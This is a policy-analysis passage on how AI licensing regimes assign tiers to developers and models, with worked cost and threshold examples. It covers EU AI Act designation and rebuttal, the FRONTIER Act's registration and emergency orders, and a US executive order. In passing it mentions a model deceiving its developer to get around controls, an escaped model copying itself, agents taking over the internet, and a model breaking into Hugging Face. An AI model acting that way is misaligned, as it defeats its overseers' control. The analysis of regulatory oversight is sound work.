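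An authority that assigns tiers itself can apply one standard to everyone, but it needs a large staff. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 40 more models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2027. If five evaluators spent three months on each, the authority would need 50 evaluators for those models alone. Assignment can also be slow even when the numbers are clear, as ChatGPT's late designation under the Digital Services Act showed.

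The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would have very large developers hire licensed private verification organisations. Each organisation would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the organisation would have seven days to report it. But neither these organisations nor the auditors of large developers would decide a developer's tier, as both would start work only after the developer had concluded that it was large or very large. A licensing regime could close this gap by having the verifier also certify the developer's compute, spending and test results.

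The developer would still choose and pay its reviewer. The bill forbids a large developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A strict auditor could still lose the client the following year. Verification organisations have a reason to be strict, because they can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they reported the problem and the developer ignored their advice. But the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the licence is most of what they stand to lose. The simplest remedy is for the authority to choose the verifier and charge the developer a fee.

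Even without such a law, six companies that signed the Trump administration's voluntary AI accord have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will do the hiring, so the accord has the same weakness.

A regime can also use a different arrangement for each criterion. In the invented three-tier scheme, the developer could declare its planned compute, which determines whether it needs Tier 3 approval. A verifier could test finished models for Tier 2. The authority would keep the power to overrule both.

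### Notification and designation in the EU

The EU relies on developers to declare their models and lets the Commission correct them. The European Commission's guidelines describe most of the procedure:

1. The developer estimates the model's training compute before the large pretraining run.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. This can be well before training ends.
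3. The model belongs to the systemic-risk class from the moment it meets the condition, without any decision by the Commission. The developer can object in its notification, but its duties continue in the meantime.
4. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer.
5. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold under the Annex XIII criteria, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.
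6. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class and keeps it up to date.

The two kinds of designation take effect at different times. A developer that failed to notify is bound by the duties from the day its model met the condition, so if the Commission finds out a year later, the developer has been in breach for a year. A developer below the threshold is bound only from the day the Commission informs it. This is fair, because only the first developer could have worked out its own status.

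The EU procedure has a gap for small, efficient models. Under the Act, a model is in the class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever compute it used. But until the Commission adopts other indicators, only compute triggers the duty to notify. A small developer whose model matched the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be subject to the full duties without having to notify the Commission. The scientific panel could alert the Commission if it noticed such a model, but the Commission would not be obliged to designate it.

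Notifications also contain little information about what a model can do. Under the guidelines, developers mainly submit their compute estimate and the method behind it. A developer that objects to the classification should add actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design and training data too. The Commission may therefore learn less about models whose developers accept the classification, and these models are likely to include the most capable ones. Asking every developer for the same information would fix this with little extra work, since developers will have most of it anyway.

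The public list lets customers and competitors spot a missing model. It would be more useful if it also included the models whose developers had successfully objected, with a short reason for each. The threat of fines is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge whether it makes developers more forthcoming.

### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act relies even more on the developer. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee that covers the cost of running the register. The first statement is due a year after the bill becomes law or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the information in the statement changes materially. The Under Secretary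 of Commerce for AI Security publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

This resembles a licence, but the registration clause does not let the Under Secretary refuse a statement or add a developer that has not filed one. The government would have to take such a developer to court, whereas the Commission can designate a model even if its developer has not reported it.

The statement would be little help in finding such developers. It covers the firm's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not the compute, revenue and spending that make a developer large. Officials therefore could not tell from it whether a firm belonged in the "very large" tier. Frontier developers in the lowest tier do not register at all, so the government might first hear of one when it released a model or reported an incident.

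A large developer that fails to file, files false information or pays its fee late faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer must spend at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months to count as large, so the penalty is at most about 1% of its average yearly AI spending. If being classified as large cost a firm $5 million a year in audits and paperwork, this penalty alone would not make registering worthwhile, even if the firm were certain to be caught.

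The bill's other penalties change that calculation. A large developer that hid its status would probably also have failed to publish a risk framework and hire an auditor, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A 2% chance of paying the maximum for one violation for a year is an expected penalty of $7.3 million, more than the firm would save. The deterrent therefore depends on a realistic chance that someone will discover the firm and on courts imposing penalties near the maximum.

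A better rule would require statements from firms that believe they are below the threshold. Every company that spends more than, say, $100 million a year on AI could report its largest training run, its AI spending and its revenue, and name the tier it thinks it belongs in. A senior executive would sign the statement. A firm trying to evade a higher tier would then have to give false figures instead of staying silent, and officials would have a list of the firms most likely to cross the threshold next. An honest firm would need a few days a year to prepare the statement.

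### "Covered frontier models" in the United States

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the classification decision to the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", in consultation with other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The test is a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The order does not mention a compute threshold, revenue, number of users or biological weapons.

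Participation under the executive order is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A draft of the order set the access period at 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

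Sacks also wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not new version numbers of existing models. The order does not include that condition. It would be a risky test, because several small improvements can add up to a dangerous ability without any one looking like a step-change. A fixed benchmark score would avoid this problem, provided the NSA tested each new version.

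The administration completed the framework on 1 August and showed it only to selected companies (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House did not disclose the framework's metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its publication. By 13 October the White House had still not released the framework, and it remained unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

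A developer cannot classify itself under a secret framework. Keeping the test questions secret may be justified, since a developer could train on them and an enemy could learn what the NSA knows how to measure. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rest of the framework. Smaller and open-source developers, which Stan reports were mostly left out of the preview, cannot tell whether they should ask for an assessment, while the largest firms can plan around the rules.

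Another concern is that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before government agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and seem well placed to catch technical mistakes. They also take no money from AI developers, so they avoid the main weakness of a private auditor. But they would be less independent of the government than a private auditor, and they seem poorly placed to resist political pressure, because they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

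An authority that assigns tiers could use them to put political pressure on companies. A Cato Institute analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* warned that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. According to the article, the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. The authority needs to publish its criteria and give written reasons, partly so that a firm can show when officials have treated it differently from its rivals.

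Some observers think the United States already has a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary" regime, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes a similar view. Both cite the government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June. Those restrictions came before the framework was ready, so they are weak evidence about how the NSA's test works, but they do show that the government can block a release by other means. After June, developers may treat a voluntary request as mandatory, in which case the NSA's secret threshold would work much like a licensing threshold.

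The order would still leave a large gap if it were binding. The 30-day access period is counted back from a planned release date, and a model kept for the developer's own use would have no such date. This gap matters because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

### National or international classification

An international regime could let each national authority classify its own firms, give the job to a common body, or combine national classification with international review. National classification is the fastest and easiest to agree on because each authority already has legal power over its firms and can visit them. But it leaves the decision to a government that may want its firms to outcompete foreign rivals.

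Suppose Tier 3 approval would delay a company's training run and cost it $500 million. Skipping the approval would add a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $4 trillion, an expected loss of $4 billion. If the company's home country would suffer 5% of the damage, the country's expected loss is $200 million. The country therefore gains $300 million by putting the run in Tier 2, although the expected loss to the world is eight times what the company saves. Competition strengthens the incentive to classify runs too low, because a country that expects others to do so will see little benefit in being strict alone.

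A common body would have no national champion to protect, and it could apply the same tests everywhere. But it would need access to the most valuable secrets of companies and governments. Conner asks whether the American framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign reviewers cannot check whether a state applied a classified benchmark correctly. A common body might also be slow, and large states would probably demand a veto over its decisions.

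National classification with international review looks more workable. The national authority would decide first and send its reasons to the international body. That body could raise a tier but not lower it, because the review is meant to catch tiers that are too low. To protect secrets, the home authority could run an agreed set of tests at the developer's site while foreign inspectors watched. The state whose firm was under review should have no vote. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China vetoes on the executive council of their proposed treaty. If those vetoes extended to classifications, each country could block corrections to its own firms' tiers, and these are the two countries where review would matter most.

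The review body could examine a random sample of ordinary cases. If it checked 10% of all classifications and a country had placed ten models too low, it would have a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. Checking 20% would raise the chance to 89%. But a 10% sample would miss a single important case nine times out of ten, so the body should review every run just below the Tier 3 threshold before the run starts.

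Detection deters a government only if it leads to a penalty. In the example above, the country gains $300 million by classifying the run too low. If reviewers caught a third of such cases, the penalty would have to exceed $900 million to remove the incentive. A fine of that size would be hard to collect from a state, but other members could limit its access to advanced chips or refuse to let the company sell its models in their countries.

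Control over market access can help correct classifications that are too low, even without a treaty. The EU's rules apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. If a government classifies its own firm too low, the Commission can still put the same model in the EU's higher class. This check depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. It does not cover state laboratories or companies that use their best models only internally, and in those cases other countries would have to rely on inspections and on records of chips and electricity.

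## Deciding borderline cases and disputes

Any classification rule leaves some cases in doubt, and developers will contest many of them. The authority first has to find out whether the doubt comes from an imprecise compute estimate, a vague definition, or a noisy test, because each needs a different remedy.

### Four causes of doubt

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain measurement | A model completes 3 of 10 simulated attacks when the pass mark is 50% | More runs or a better estimate, then a rule for any doubt that remains |
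| Unclear legal term | A model breaks into a browser and an operating system, and the rule refers to "many" hardened systems | A binding interpretation, ideally before the case arises |
| Criteria that disagree | A model falls below every compute threshold but does very well on a cyber test | An order of precedence fixed in advance |
| Correct measurement that misstates the risk | A wasteful training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP but produces a mediocre model | Rebuttal by the developer, or designation by the authority if the measurement understates the risk |

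A case can be borderline or disputed for more than one reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, raises a legal question about the EU's distillation exception, and there is also a gap in the published compute figures. An authority should settle the legal question first, because the answer determines which figures it needs.

If the same measurement keeps misstating the risk, the authority should change the threshold instead of correcting for the error one model at a time. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU's 2023 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. If most of those models' developers objected, the Commission would have to decide dozens of cases that a single amendment could have prevented.

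### The EU's rebuttal procedure

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a developer that objects to its model's classification must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics".

The developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It can also concede that the model has them but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines give no example of the second case, so most developers would probably make the first argument.

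The European Commission considers actual or forecast benchmark results and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one at 10^26. The Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider evidence that becomes available after the notification. It can allow for uncertainty in its decision and set conditions for a later reassessment.

Safeguards generally don't affect whether a developer belongs to the class. A developer cannot leave the class by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests, though it can use those refusals to meet its duty to reduce risk. This seems right, because a developer that escaped the duties by adding safeguards would then be free to remove them.

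The developer bears the burden of proof. Before rejecting an objection, the Commission must send the developer a draft of the decision and let it see the file and respond. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the objection.

The duties continue while the developer waits for a decision, so a developer that stopped complying and then lost would be in breach for the whole period. If the developer wins, the duties end only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its evidence proves misleading.

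A developer whose model the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

Under the capability standard, the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, not with a fixed level. As the frontier advances, a model just above 10^25 FLOP becomes easier to exempt, which partly makes up for an outdated threshold. But the standard can also exempt a dangerous model because others have overtaken it, a weakness it shares with compute thresholds that move with the frontier. Designation may not cover that model either, since it relies on a similar comparison. A licensing regime should let developers rebut the presumption only by showing that their model is below a fixed level of dangerous capability.

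### Court review and the ByteDance precedent

A developer can ask the General Court to annul the Commission's decision. If the decision imposes a fine, the court can also raise or lower it, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *About the General Court*. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision.

Court review is slow compared with AI development. The General Court annulled the November 2023 fee decisions in September 2025, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*. A frontier model would probably be out of date after 22 months, so the Commission's decision matters more to most developers than the possibility of an appeal.

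No developer appears to have publicly contested a classification under the AI Act. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, made on 29 August 2026, concerned safety, security and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer could have objected without the public knowing, since a successful objection would keep its model off the public list.

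The nearest precedent comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which presumes that a platform above certain thresholds is a "gatekeeper" with extra duties. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that most of its market value came from China and that its low turnover in the EU showed it had little impact there. The General Court rejected this, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation* explains that the Commission was also right to disregard arguments about the law's policy aims. An AI developer would therefore do better to present test results than to argue that the law was not meant to cover its kind of model.

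The court required ByteDance's arguments to "manifestly call into question" the presumption. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes this as a reversed burden of proof with a high standard of evidence. ByteDance appealed, and at a hearing in May 2026 it argued that it only had to call its status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). ByteDance also complained that the General Court had merged two separate tests into one demanding standard, "a high degree of plausibility" (Wolters Kluwer, *Take a big basket everyone looks small*).

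The same argument would be harder to make under the AI Act, because Article 52 requires the developer to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines use the DMA's wording for developers that dispute their model's capabilities, so a ruling on that wording would probably affect them too.

### The burden of proof for emergency restrictions

Two American proposals put the burden on the government, but they concern emergency restrictions on a model rather than its developer's tier.

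| Procedure | Who must make the case | What applies meanwhile | Who reviews or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rebuttal | The developer | All the systemic-risk duties | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | The restriction, for a limited time | An administrative hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department | No restriction until a judge orders one | A federal judge in Washington |

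Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order was issued, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Once the order was issued, the developer could demand an expedited hearing. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

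Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October 2026, would require a judge's order before the government could restrict a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which calls the text an early, private draft, says that only the Commerce Department could request the order and that no other federal agency could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Anthropic has an interest in the question because the government restricted its models in June.

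A judge is a useful check on a government that might punish a company for political reasons. But a judge would need time to understand the evidence, during which an escaped model could copy itself elsewhere. Letting the Secretary act immediately, but requiring a judge's approval to continue beyond a few days, would address both concerns.

### The cost rule

When measurement leaves real doubt about the right tier, the authority can choose the tier with the lower expected loss. Let p be the probability that the higher tier is right, L_over the loss from classifying too high, and L_under the loss from classifying too low.

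- Expected cost of assigning the higher tier: (1 − p) × C_over
- Expected cost of assigning the lower tier: p × C_under

The higher tier is the cheaper choice when:

p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

Suppose an unnecessary licence costs $20 million in audits and delay, and a missed dangerous model costs $1 billion. The authority should then assign the higher tier if the probability that this tier is correct is more than $20 million ÷ $1.02 billion, or about 2%. Both costs are invented, and the next table shows how the threshold changes with them.

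| Cost of classifying too high | Cost of classifying too low | Assign the higher tier above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| $20 million | $100 million | 17% |
| $200 million | $1 billion | 17% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |

The cost of classifying a model too low is the average harm that the higher tier's duties would have prevented. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and those duties would make it one percentage point less likely, that cost is $1 billion. Using the full $100 billion would overstate it, since most models classified too low would never cause a catastrophe. It would also lower the threshold for the higher tier to 0.02% and put nearly every doubtful model in that tier.

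The authority can apply the rule to the model that completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks. If the authority considered every success rate equally likely before the test, there is about an 11% chance that the model's true rate is above 50%. That is well over the 2% line, so the authority would assign the higher tier. If assigning too high a tier cost $200 million, the line would be 17%, and the authority would assign the lower tier for the same result.

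More testing may be better than either choice. If thirty more runs brought the model's total to 12 successful attacks out of 40, the chance that its true success rate was above 50% would fall to about 0.6%, and the authority could assign the lower tier even with the 2% threshold. The extra runs are worth paying for if they cost much less than $20 million. OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its precautionary classifications.

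The rule also helps explain why the burden of proof can differ between tiers and emergency orders. If suspending a popular model for 45 days cost $4.5 billion, and leaving a dangerous one in use cost $10 billion on average, the government should suspend a model only if it was more than 31% likely to be dangerous. It makes sense to require much more evidence from the government before it stops a model than before it sends in an auditor.

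### Who disputes the costs

Estimates of the harm from being too strict or too lenient are very uncertain, and the people who make them often have a stake in the result. A developer knows best what a delay would cost but has a reason to exaggerate it. An authority will take the blame for a catastrophe but not for products that nobody built, so it has a reason to underestimate the harm from being too strict.

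People disagree even more about how much harm would result from missing a dangerous model. According to CNA, Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that a group of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months, while President Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces". Baker Botts points out that the incidents AI laboratories have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. This is some evidence against the highest estimates, but a few years of experience, mostly with weaker models, can't rule out a 1% annual chance of catastrophe.

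The parties often don't need to agree on how much missing a dangerous model would cost. If there is an 11% chance that the higher tier is right, and assigning it wrongly costs $20 million, the higher tier has the lower expected cost as long as missing a dangerous model would cost more than about $160 million. Someone who estimates that cost at $500 million and someone who estimates it at $50 billion should both choose the higher tier.

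An authority should set the costs for each tier boundary in advance, publish them and review them every year. If it estimated them again for each case, a developer with good economists could argue its way into a lower tier without disputing any of the test results.

### Advance rulings and deadlines

A developer could avoid many disputes by asking the authority to classify a planned run before buying the chips. Tax authorities give similar rulings on planned transactions. The classification would bind the authority if the developer described its plan truthfully and followed it, perhaps with a 10% allowance for extra compute.

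The EU already offers something close to this, because a developer can notify the Commission before training and object on the basis of forecasts. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, so the developer may have to start training, or cancel the chips it has reserved, without an answer.

Advance rulings suit legal questions and compute estimates better than capabilities, which nobody can reliably forecast. A ruling on capabilities could be conditional. For example, the authority could put a run in the lower tier provided that every checkpoint scores below 35% on the cyber test.

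The rules also need a default outcome for when the authority misses a deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through when the authority was short of staff, while automatic refusal would let officials block a developer by doing nothing. The default could depend on whether a mistake is reversible. A hosted model could stay in the lower tier until the authority decided, but a developer waiting to publish weights or start a very large run would have to ask a court to order a decision.

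### Status during a dispute

The EU keeps the higher duties in force, which works well when those duties are tests and reports but is much more expensive when the developer needs approval to train. Leaving the 20,000-chip cluster from earlier examples idle costs $864,000 a day, or about $26 million a month, at $1.80 an hour for each chip.

A dispute over compute need not delay the start of a run. Suppose a developer and the authority disagree about whether a run will cross an approval threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the training cluster would take 73 days to perform half that much computation. The developer could train up to that halfway point under the higher tier's security rules while the authority decided. If the authority had not decided by then, the developer would save a checkpoint and wait.

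*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry group, objected to this power when the regulation was in draft. It argued that the Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, not the models inside them, and that measures against models could disrupt many downstream products and might be unworkable for open-source models.

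The group also objected that developers would have no right to be heard. The final regulation kept the power, and the clause creating it does not mention a hearing. A hearing within a few days after the order, like the expedited one in the FRONTIER Act, would largely meet that objection without delaying an urgent order.

### Experts, secret evidence and published reasons

Independent experts can settle disputes over how to count compute or whether a test brought out a model's full ability. The EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A panel is less suited to deciding what a legal term means or how serious a false alarm is, since neither is a technical question.

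Because the field is small, it is hard to guarantee that experts are independent of AI developers. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can also object to the choice. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would leave few experts, so requiring experts to disclose past ties and excluding those with recent ones seems a reasonable compromise.

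Some of the evidence will be secret. A developer may not want rivals to see its training methods, and the authority may not want anyone to see its test questions. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can show the unredacted file to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who must not share it with the developer that hired them. The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

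A licensing authority could use the same arrangement for classification disputes. If the evidence included classified benchmarks, the outside experts would need security clearance. The main drawback is that the developer's own engineers, who know the model best, could not point out mistakes. The authority could reduce this problem by giving the developer a summary of each disputed test, with the kind of task and the score but not the questions.

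The authority should publish its reasons, with secrets removed, so that the next developer in a similar position can tell whether an objection is worth making.

### Disputes between states

Inside the EU, one state can't put a planned training run for a general-purpose model in Tier 2 while another puts it in Tier 3, because only the Commission enforces the rules for these models. A member state that disagrees with a Commission decision can challenge it in the General Court.

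No court has automatic authority over disputes between the United States and China. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and its cases usually take years. A treaty would therefore need its own procedure for settling disputes. A standing technical panel could decide factual questions, such as how much compute a run will use. Three arbitrators could decide what the treaty means. Each state would choose one, and those two would choose the third.

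Neither state should be able to gain by prolonging the dispute. If the run could continue indefinitely during a dispute, its home state would have a reason to delay until training was over. A rival state could hold back a competitor by objecting repeatedly if every objection stopped the run. Halting the 20,000-chip cluster for 60 days would cost about $52 million in idle chips, and the lost time could matter far more.

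One solution is to let the run continue up to the largest amount of compute that both states agree needs no further approval. The objecting state would have ten days to show the panel a plausible case. If it failed, the run could continue past that limit. If it succeeded, the developer would have to stop at the limit until the panel or the arbitrators decided, which they would have to do within perhaps 60 days. A state that made a baseless objection would pay for any delay it caused.

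When it applies the cost rule, the panel should count harm everywhere, not only in the developer's home state. If the panel is still undecided at the deadline, it should keep the run below the limit when the probability of danger is above the threshold, even if well under 50%.

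## Moving a developer or model to another tier

A correct tier assignment can become wrong when the developer trains its model further, connects it to new tools or cuts its spending. Changing a threshold moves many developers at once, but a regime also needs rules for moving a single developer or model.

### What should prompt a move

| Event | Direction | Automatic or decided? | When it should take effect |
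|---|---|---|---|
| Further training takes compute past a threshold | Up | Automatic | When the developer learns it will cross |
| Users, revenue or spending grow past a threshold | Up | Automatic | After a notice period |
| A new test result reaches the pass mark | Up | Automatic if clear, decided if the range includes the mark | At once |
| The developer adds tools or widens permissions | Up | Decided, after a new test | Before the change goes live |
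| Serious incident or security failure | Up | Decided, with temporary restrictions meanwhile | At once |
| Better evidence shows the model is less dangerous | Down | Decided | When the authority informs the developer |
| The frontier has moved on | Down | Decided | When the authority informs the developer |
| The developer retires the model | Down | Decided, after checking for remaining copies | When the authority informs the developer |
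| Spending or users fall | Down | Automatic | After a minimum stay or below a lower threshold |

A move to another tier can be automatic if it depends on a number the developer can calculate, but it needs a decision if somebody has to judge what an event means.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, but none of them raises a developer's tier. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Raising the tier automatically after an incident would give developers a reason to report incidents late or look less hard for them. The authority could instead restrict the model for 30 days while it investigates, then raise the tier only if it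 finds that the model is more capable, or the developer's controls weaker, than it had assumed.

A model's cumulative training compute only grows, so it can move the model to a higher tier but never to a lower one. A model placed in a tier because of its compute can move down only if somebody judges it less dangerous than its compute suggests. The existence of a more advanced rival is a poor reason for that judgement, but the case is stronger if defenders have fixed the flaws the model could exploit.

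A model that a developer has withdrawn from sale but kept on its servers can still be stolen or used internally, so the security duties should last until the developer deletes every copy. A developer cannot retire a model whose weights it has published. A firm cannot leave the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, because even after deleting its frontier model, it still "has trained" one.

The same wording creates a gap when a model is sold. A company that buys a frontier model's weights, but not the firm that trained it, has not trained a frontier model and so is not a frontier developer. A $2 billion laboratory could sell its model to a company with no duties under the bill. The model's tier should carry over to its new owner.

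### Notice periods and reassessment

| Rule | When the new status begins | Time to comply | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | The first day of a month on which the firm meets both 36-month tests | 90 days after the firm "first qualifies", or a year after the bill becomes law if that is later | Automatic, when the firm fails either test on the first of a month |
| EU, compute above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the threshold | Two weeks to notify, no grace period for the other duties | A successful objection |
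| EU, designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the developer | No grace period | A request after six months, then six months after each refusal |

Ninety days is reasonable for a size test, because a 36-month total changes slowly and the firm can anticipate crossing the threshold. It would be too long for a capability test, because a developer whose model turned out to be able to attack hardened systems should not have three months before its stricter security duties began.

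Under the bill, "very large" developers need not hire a verification organisation until a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client, or 90 days after they first qualify as very large, whichever is later. This delay is useful because a duty that depends on outside specialists should not begin before any are available.

The EU's six-month rule in effect sets a minimum period of designation. If the Commission designated a model on 1 February, the developer could first ask for a reassessment on 1 August. If the Commission refused on 1 October, the developer could ask again on 1 April. The requirement for new reasons stops a developer from repeating the same argument, but it fits poorly when the designation rested on a mistake. For example, a developer may discover that a faulty test inflated the model's score, in which case only the discovery is new. An authority should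 correct such errors at any time.

The European Commission's guidelines set no similar timetable for a model placed in the class because of its compute, so its developer is not guaranteed a reassessment after six months.

### When an invented firm becomes large

Suppose the FRONTIER Act had become law in 2027 with its thresholds as introduced. A hypothetical firm has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, earns $100 million a year and began spending on AI in January 2027. The table gives its spending in millions of dollars, spread evenly over each quarter.

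| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | 36-month total on the next 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 150 |
| 2028 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 520 |
| 2029 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 150 | 1,090 |
| 2030 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 1,190 |
| 2031 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 980 |

The total is $990 million on 1 November 2029 and $1.04 billion on 1 December 2029, so the firm becomes large on the later date. It has until 1 March 2030 to publish a risk framework, hire an auditor and register.

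The firm cuts its spending from the start of 2030, but its total keeps rising for months because the window is dropping early quarters, when it spent little. The total is still just over $1 billion on 1 December 2031. It falls to $980 million on 1 January 2032, when the firm is no longer large. By then it has been spending only $40 million a quarter for more than a year.

A shorter window would follow the firm's activity more closely. With a 12-month window and a threshold of $333 million, a third of the original, the firm would have been large from 1 December 2028 to 1 November 2030. It would have entered a year earlier, while it was expanding fastest, and left 14 months earlier. The long window reduces the effect of a single unusual quarter, but a fast-growing firm benefits from the delay when its models are probably changing most.

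### Preventing repeated switching

A firm near a threshold can cross it repeatedly. Suppose a firm's 36-month totals on the first day of six successive months are $1,010 million, $990 million, $1,005 million, $995 million, $1,015 million and $985 million. With a single threshold of $1 billion, the firm enters and leaves the tier three times in half a year.

If each entry into a tier brought a new 90-day notice period, a firm that always left before the period ended would never have to comply. The word "first" in the FRONTIER Act seems to prevent this, since a firm can first qualify only once. But on that reading, a firm that returned after five years would be in breach on the day it came back. Giving a new notice period only to firms that have been out of the tier for at least a year would solve both problems.

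Separate entry and exit thresholds stop the switching itself. If firms became large at $1 billion and stopped being large only below $800 million, the second firm would enter the tier once and stay. But some firms would remain in the tier longer than they need to. If the firm in the table kept spending $40 million a quarter, it would leave on 1 July 2032, six months later than under a single threshold.

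The gap also treats equal firms differently, because a firm at $850 million would count as large if it had fallen to that total but not if it had grown to it. A minimum stay causes the same problem, but only until the stay ends. An authority could combine the two rules by releasing a firm as soon as its total fell below $800 million, or once it had stayed below $1 billion for 12 months in a row.

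A gap between the entry and exit thresholds matters even more for test scores than for spending, because scores vary by chance. A model that truly succeeds in half of simulated attacks will score below 50% in about 46% of tests with 100 runs each. If the threshold were 50% for both entering and leaving the higher tier, the developer could keep asking for new tests until one put the model in the lower tier. With an exit threshold of 40%, each attempt would have only about a 2% chance of working. The authority should still limit the number of attempts, since 20 attempts would give the developer about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once.

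### Training runs that outgrow their tier

When compute pushes a run into a higher tier, the developer has plenty of warning. The 20,000-chip cluster from earlier examples would need about 117 days for a planned run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer decides on day 90 to extend the run to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the run will cross 10^26 about eight weeks later. A developer that must apply as soon as it decides to extend will usually have an answer before then and won't have to stop training.

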